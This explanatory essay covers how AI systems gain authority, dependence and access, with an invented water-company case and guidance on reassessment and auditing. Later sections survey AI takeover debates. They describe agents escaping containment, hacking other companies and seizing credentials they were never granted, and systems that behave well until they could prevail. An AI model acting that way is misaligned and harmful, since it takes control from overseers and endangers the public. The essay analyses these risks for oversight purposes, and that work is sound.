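The scores also affect each other over time. When people have followed a system's advice for months, giving it the right to decide seems like a formality, so reliance leads to formal authority. The system then needs credentials to record or carry out its decisions. Once it can carry them out, people stop practising the manual steps and eventually can't do them.

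Some proposals would deliberately give an AI more authority when it performs well. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that an organisation continually adjust how much weight it gives an AI's recommendation and how much it gives the recommendation from its own validated process. If the AI recommended investing £10 million, the validated process recommended £4 million and each had half the weight, the organisation would invest £7 million. In simulations, this method did better than five simpler policies except when the AI was persistently poor. Unlike a fixed rule, it can also reduce the AI's authority when the evidence gets worse. But the organisation can return to the validated process only if it has kept that process working.

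An invented water company shows how the three routes can build on each other over 18 months. In March 2025 it installs an assistant that suggests how much chlorine to add to a town's water. Operators calculate each dose themselves, compare it with the suggestion and set the pumps by hand.

| Date | What changes | Who decides | Authority | Dependence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The assistant starts work | The directors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
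| June 2025 | Operators stop calculating doses because the suggestions have always matched | Nobody | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| October 2025 | A new rule tells operators to use the suggested dose unless they object | The shift manager | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| January 2026 | To save typing, the assistant gets permission to set the pumps within a narrow safe range | The IT department | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Experienced operators retire, and their replacements never learn to calculate a dose | The personnel department | 3 | 4 | 2 |
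| September 2026 | After a hot summer in which the range was often too narrow, the company widens it | An engineer | 3 | 4 | 4 |

By September 2026, the assistant could set a dose that would make people ill before the next laboratory test, and nobody on shift would know the dose was wrong. Yet each of the five changes had a sensible reason, and none would have raised any score above 3 if the company had made it alone in March 2025. Widening the range, for example, would have made no difference then, because the assistant couldn't set the pumps. The engineer may not have known the operators had stopped calculating.

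### Events that should trigger a new assessment

Each Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose lists the changes that void it, those that need only a partial retest and those that are merely cosmetic. Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include a new kind of use, a more serious class of action, the removal of a critical control, a new owner, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and a model update that could alter the tested behaviour. In their example of a bank's payments agent, a new model version suspends the Profile until someone retests the agent, and the bank's governance committee can see the suspension the same day.

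An assessor can use the same approach for all three routes:

| Event | Scores that may change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Dependence and access | The error rate, the catch rate and how the model uses its tools |
| Added tool | Access | What the system can now reach, directly or indirectly |
| Widened credential | Access | The worst thing the new permission allows, and who could undo it |
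| Changed owner | Any of the three | Whether the new owner knows the limits and can enforce them |
| Staff cuts among reviewers | Dependence | The time for each case, the catch rate and the fallback |
| Falling override rate | Dependence | A new seeded-error test |

The last two are easy to overlook because nothing in the software changes. Hsu and colleagues don't list staff cuts among their examples. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of changes that bring an older system under the directive, such as serving a different group of people, and of changes that don't, such as security patches. None of its examples concerns the people who review the system's output.

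A falling override rate may mean that the claims assistant has improved. If the vendor halved the assistant's error rate, staff would have fewer errors to reject. A seeded-error test can show whether the assistant has improved or staff have become less attentive.

Hsu and colleagues say it is still unclear which changes need a full new evaluation. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to retest only the affected route after a small change, then recheck the whole profile in case two high scores now combine.

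### Fixed dates or events

Reviews triggered by events would have covered four of the water company's five changes, but not the operators' decision to stop calculating, because it happened gradually and nobody announced it. A regular measurement or a scheduled review could have caught that change.

Yearly reviews alone would have worked badly too. A review in March 2026 would have recorded a profile of 3, 3, 2, and the next would have come six months after the engineer widened the range. If changes happen at random times, the average delay before the next review is six months with yearly reviews and about two weeks with monthly ones.

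Event triggers also depend on people admitting that something important has changed. In 2009, draft US rules for reauthorising government computer systems after a "significant change" drew comments from practitioners. One of them, Walter Houser, wrote on the wiki of OWASP, a software security group, that many agencies treated no change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation, and that some might delay valuable upgrades for the same reason (*NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F*, 2009). This is one person's old opinion, but the incentive still exists. An organisation can reduce it by having software open a review whenever someone adds a tool or expands a credential's permissions.

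US bank regulators removed the annual review requirement from their guidance on statistical models in April 2026, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. Review timing now depends on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. This may suit a formula that stays the same for years, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI. Its advice that banks watch for conditions that could make an unimportant model important is still useful for those systems. The water company's assistant, for example, scored 1 on every route when it was first deployed.

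Using both methods is safer, and the Canadian government requires both for its questionnaire. The insurer could check permissions, staffing and override rates every month, since software can do most of that cheaply. The insurer could repeat the full assessment every year and after any serious trigger. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option: approval lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it or retests the system.

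### Who should do the assessment

The person who runs a system shouldn't have the final say on whether it is safe enough. NIST's *RMF Authorize Step FAQs* (2021) explains that under US federal rules, the owner of a computer system can't also be the official who authorises it, because of the conflict of interest. For example, the insurer's claims manager may have promised the directors savings that depend on a low score.

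Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that the new guidance puts less emphasis on independence than the old guidance did and more on the rigor of the review. This change has some merit, because an experienced claims handler might find problems that an outside auditor with a checklist would miss. But she would find it hard to report that her own colleagues approve claims without reading them, so someone outside the department should at least run the tests of staff.

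Few people can examine all three routes well. The insurer may need a lawyer to read the rules and contracts, someone who understands claims to design the seeded errors, and a security engineer to trace the permissions. One person should still write the combined judgement. If the specialists only filed separate reports, they might all miss that unread approvals and the power to change bank details are dangerous together.

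### Judging someone else's assessment

Directors, regulators and customers often see only an assessment that someone else has made. They should find out whether the assessor examined the running system or only its paperwork:

| Question | Good evidence | Sign of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What did they assess? | A dated configuration with the model version and account names | Only a product name |
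| How did they find the permissions? | Records from the systems that enforce them | The policy or the vendor's description |
| How do they know that people check the output? | A catch rate from a seeded-error test | "A human approves every decision" |
| Could the work continue without the system? | Results from a withdrawal test | A continuity plan that nobody has tried |
| How did they treat unknowns? | They marked them as unknown and assumed the worst | They left them blank or scored them as low |
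| What has changed since? | A dated list of changes | "No significant changes", without a list |

The Canadian questionnaire tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its system can get a better score than one that has investigated. When judging criticality, it is safer to score an unknown as high until someone finds the answer.

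An assessment that finds no surprises also deserves suspicion. Hsu and colleagues expect tests of real deployments to find controls that exist in the documents but not in the settings, and permissions broader than the policy allows. A small, well-run system might have neither problem, but its assessor should be able to explain how she checked. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of an agent if the organisation can't list its tools on request, however little autonomy the organisation claims it has.

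"We found no errors" means little without the number of cases. If an assessor checks $n$ independent cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 50 cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, worse than the claims assistant's 5%. To show a rate below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error, and more if many came from the same clinic and were likely to go wrong together.

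## Whether criticality arrives gradually or at a single point

An insurer that underestimates how critical its claims assistant is can reassess it, compensate the patients and carry on. If an AI system became able to overpower the people in charge of it, a second assessment might come too late. Some researchers expect a single moment after which nobody could correct a misaligned AI, while others expect a long period in which corrections become harder one by one.

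### How fast each route grows

The three routes grow at different speeds:

| Route | How it usually grows | What warning people get | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | In steps, each with a date | A proposal, a vote or a contract | Another document, if someone still has the power to issue it |
| De facto dependence | By drift, over months or years | None, unless someone measures it | New staff, practice and procedures |
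| Operational access | In jumps, sometimes within a minute | A log entry, if anyone reads it | Withdrawing the credential, unless the system has obtained others |

Access can jump when an administrator issues a credential or, as at PocketOS, when an agent finds one.

Reliance on an AI system can grow gradually and still reach a point after which the system can't be switched off safely. Suppose a tax office could replace its AI system in one week when the system is new, but the replacement time doubles every year as experienced staff leave. The government can survive for 26 weeks without the revenue. A replacement would take 16 weeks after four years and 32 weeks after five. About eight months into the fifth year, the office loses the ability to switch the system off safely, although nothing unusual happens that day. People who expect gradual change and people who expect a single point may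 both be right about the same system. They would still disagree about whether anyone could see the point coming and stop before reaching it.

### The first test that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would kill us all. They think the decisive test comes when a system is first able to prevail against humanity. Before then, people can learn from watching systems fail. Afterwards, as a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* puts it, "failure kills the observer". The commenter adds that a smooth transition between the two situations doesn't help, because the lessons from the first must still hold in the second.

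*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that defends this argument, gives the example of Viking 1, a lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA lost it for good. The engineers had prepared a way to correct mistakes, but this mistake disabled it. An AI system that could alter its own logs or block its own shutdown would create the same problem.

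The essay also considers the objection that people will get many smaller tests first. A founder can redesign a shoe as often as she likes but may get only one chance to make the shoe company succeed. Similarly, France fought many separate engagements in 1940 as German battalions crossed the border one after another, but it had no time to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the next.

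If this is right, formal authority hardly matters. An electricity company can refuse to let an AI system run the grid, but that won't stop a system that can get the grid's passwords. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and started hacking other companies two months later, though nobody had granted them that access.

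The same incidents also support the other side, because people survived them and could study what went wrong. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that we can learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, including failed AI takeover attempts. People sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer but similar enough conditions. Christiano objected in an earlier post, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, that needing to succeed on the first critical try doesn't rule out learning beforehand.

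The disagreement is therefore about how closely practice on weaker systems can match the real situation. A system that would lose a confrontation has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals, and that reason disappears once it would win. No test on a weaker system fully reproduces this change. Researchers might get close by making a system believe it could win, but only if it didn't realise it was being tested.

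Carlsmith also distinguishes a single agent that could take over alone from a group that could do so only by coordinating. Society could avoid the first danger by never letting one system become that powerful relative to everyone else. Avoiding the second would be harder if superhuman agents did much of the economy's work. A Lawfare review calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven, partly because they leave open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

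### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any hostile AI or sudden leap in capability. Institutions respond to people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI did the work and guarded the borders, and taxes on its owners funded the government, that reason would weaken. People might still have a vote, but strikes, emigration and refusal to serve would no longer put much pressure on governments or companies.

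The effects could also reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers might lobby for laws that suit automated businesses, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue might pass them.

This is de facto dependence on the scale of a society, and an assessor looking at one deployment could miss it. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked, with correct permissions and careful reviewers, so there would be no malfunction to correct. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something similar in July 2025 as the third of three "scary categories" of AI risk. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that people were working to prevent the first two, misuse and a rogue AI, but did not say the same about the third, a society that has to rely on AI it can't understand.

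The argument is weakest in its claim that disempowerment would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Slow change leaves people time to react, for example by reserving some offices for humans or giving citizens a share of AI companies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

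Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison because their governments need taxpayers less. Some give their citizens little say, but Norway's government still answers to voters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. However, Norway still needs people to run its offices and its economy, so the comparison covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

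### A slow decline that ends suddenly

The influential essay *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes both slow and sudden failure, beginning with the slow kind. Machine learning is good at improving what people can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a system could lower the number of reported crimes without preventing any. As such systems run more of society, the measurements keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to steer it.

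In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that try to expand their influence. They behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, makes many of them fail at once, when people already rely on automation too heavily to recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one event triggers a catastrophe.

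Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't simply take work back after delegating it to billions of AI systems, because they would have no other way to get it done and the systems could stop them from trying. Restoring the manual skills would remove the dependence, but the systems would still have the access that lets them interfere.

His recent warnings concern a much shorter period. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people who want to stop them are powerless. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he considers the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

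Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the next 6 to 12 months in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week. Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers don't slow down. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since a constant risk that reached 50% over three years would be about 21% a year.

These numbers depend on how soon anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance that this happens within a year on the current path. He expects that if AI speeds up its own development, people could lose control at some point along the way. Slowing down halfway would be difficult because thieves could steal the system, or the methods for building it, from a company that had paused. He therefore wants the companies to pause progress on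 algorithms until they can protect the algorithms.

He is a well-informed expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. The percentages are still his judgement, because there are no past takeovers to base them on. His warning does show that a gradual decline need not be slow. It could happen in several stages and still be over within a year, which is less time than the Nordic accountants needed to recover their skills.

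### Organisations that decide how much power AI has

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about a sudden loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. Organisations give AI most of its power by connecting it to tools and letting it make decisions, and they tend to do this slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A company would normally want to see a system succeed at minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

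Even if nobody has solved alignment, limits on deployment such as least privilege, monitoring and automatic cut-offs can therefore contain a system whose goals are wrong. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* summarises this school of thought as the view that society will have time to adapt, mostly through conventional public policy.

The two have since updated their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

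Many of the cases in earlier sections fit this view. The insurer gave its claims assistant permission to change bank details and could revoke that permission in an afternoon. But organisations often grant access carelessly and don't use the control they have. And a good record on minor tasks is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when it had more to gain.

### Keeping access below capability

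Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works only if organisations can keep a system's access below what it is capable of using. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable system would get around any such limit.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can already get past limits that their developers meant to enforce, but not that stronger limits would fail too. Even if a sandbox contains every current system, it may not contain one that can find flaws the sandbox's designers can't. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control, so limiting its access during training wouldn't limit what it could do afterwards. It could also get access through people, for instance by persuading an engineer that it needs a password.

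The most useful evidence would come from running the same containment test on increasingly capable systems and seeing whether the escape rate rises. If it rose with each generation, a company relying on access limits would at least know that its safety margin was shrinking.

### Reversing dependence after someone notices it

A single organisation can usually recover if it has enough time. The Nordic accounting firm rebuilt its skills in about two years, but it could take courses and pay a vendor for help while everyone else carried on as normal. Its recovery is weak evidence about a society in which most firms have lost the same skills.

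Noticing the problem may also not be enough. Suppose an insurer can handle a claim for £5 with AI or £30 with trained staff. Even if all ten insurers in a market agreed that they had become too dependent on AI, the first to go back to manual work would have to raise prices and would lose customers. A regulator could solve this by making all ten keep a minimum number of trained reviewers. But insurers abroad might not have to follow the rule, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination.

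In some existing tests, reviewers missed most of the errors, so such tests can show that people have stopped checking. But they can't establish whether a government would act on the results when the AI seemed to be working well.

### Small dependencies that fail together

The sudden breakdown Christiano describes requires many separate systems to fail at once. Parts of this already happen. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and one outage can take down competing services.

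So far the affected services have recovered, usually within a day, partly because everything around them still worked. Recovery could be much harder if several sectors failed together. A power company needs phones to coordinate repair crews, the phone network needs electricity, and both need payment systems to buy parts. Each company might have a good recovery plan that depends on the other two running.

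An ordinary outage is also a poor guide to systems that stop cooperating on purpose, because engineers who repair a faulty database don't have to worry that it will resist. We have no example of AI systems in several sectors turning against their operators together, but that is weak evidence that they won't, because in Christiano's account they would behave well until they had a good chance of succeeding.

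### The November 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He thought people accepted this because they considered it inevitable, not because they considered it good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as Ball's personal view.

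In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who fits this description. He said rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying.

The argument became public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

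Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

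Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. They were also often talking about different routes:

| Who | What they were worried about or willing to accept | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Opposes a "handover" of society to AI | Formal authority |
| Amodei, in February | Would turn over some life-critical decisions | Formal authority over particular decisions |
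| Amodei, in his reply | Opposes government by AI | Formal authority over society |
| Amodei, in his reply | Accepts AI doing some whole tasks | Access, and dependence if people stop checking |
| Altman, at the UN in September | Fears decisions that people "no longer understand or control" | Dependence |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | Fears that nobody will understand finance, politics or science | Dependence |

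Amodei's distinction works well for formal authority. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its route through traffic but has no right to write traffic law. The distinction works less well for dependence, because automating enough tasks can leave people unable to govern even if they keep every right to do so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. If Anthropic's engineers lost the ability to check that code, they would depend on Claude even though no one at the company had given it the right to make decisions.

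Amodei acknowledges part of this danger. He said slowing or stopping some deployments might make sense, and that AI building its own successors with too little supervision could outpace people's ability to control it. His critics' position has the same gap. An executive who promises that people will stay in charge rules out a formal transfer of power, but makes no commitment about how many decisions people will still understand.

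Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his previous remarks on the subject. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls Axios's framing uncharitable, because people already delegate some decisions whenever they use a coding agent.

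Mowshowitz mainly objects that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping control of superintelligence. He considers every alternative to a handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, would instead use AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world, though he too thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own development work they have automated. Such reports would track dependence as it grows, which matters because a promise never to hand over power can remain unbroken until the power is gone.
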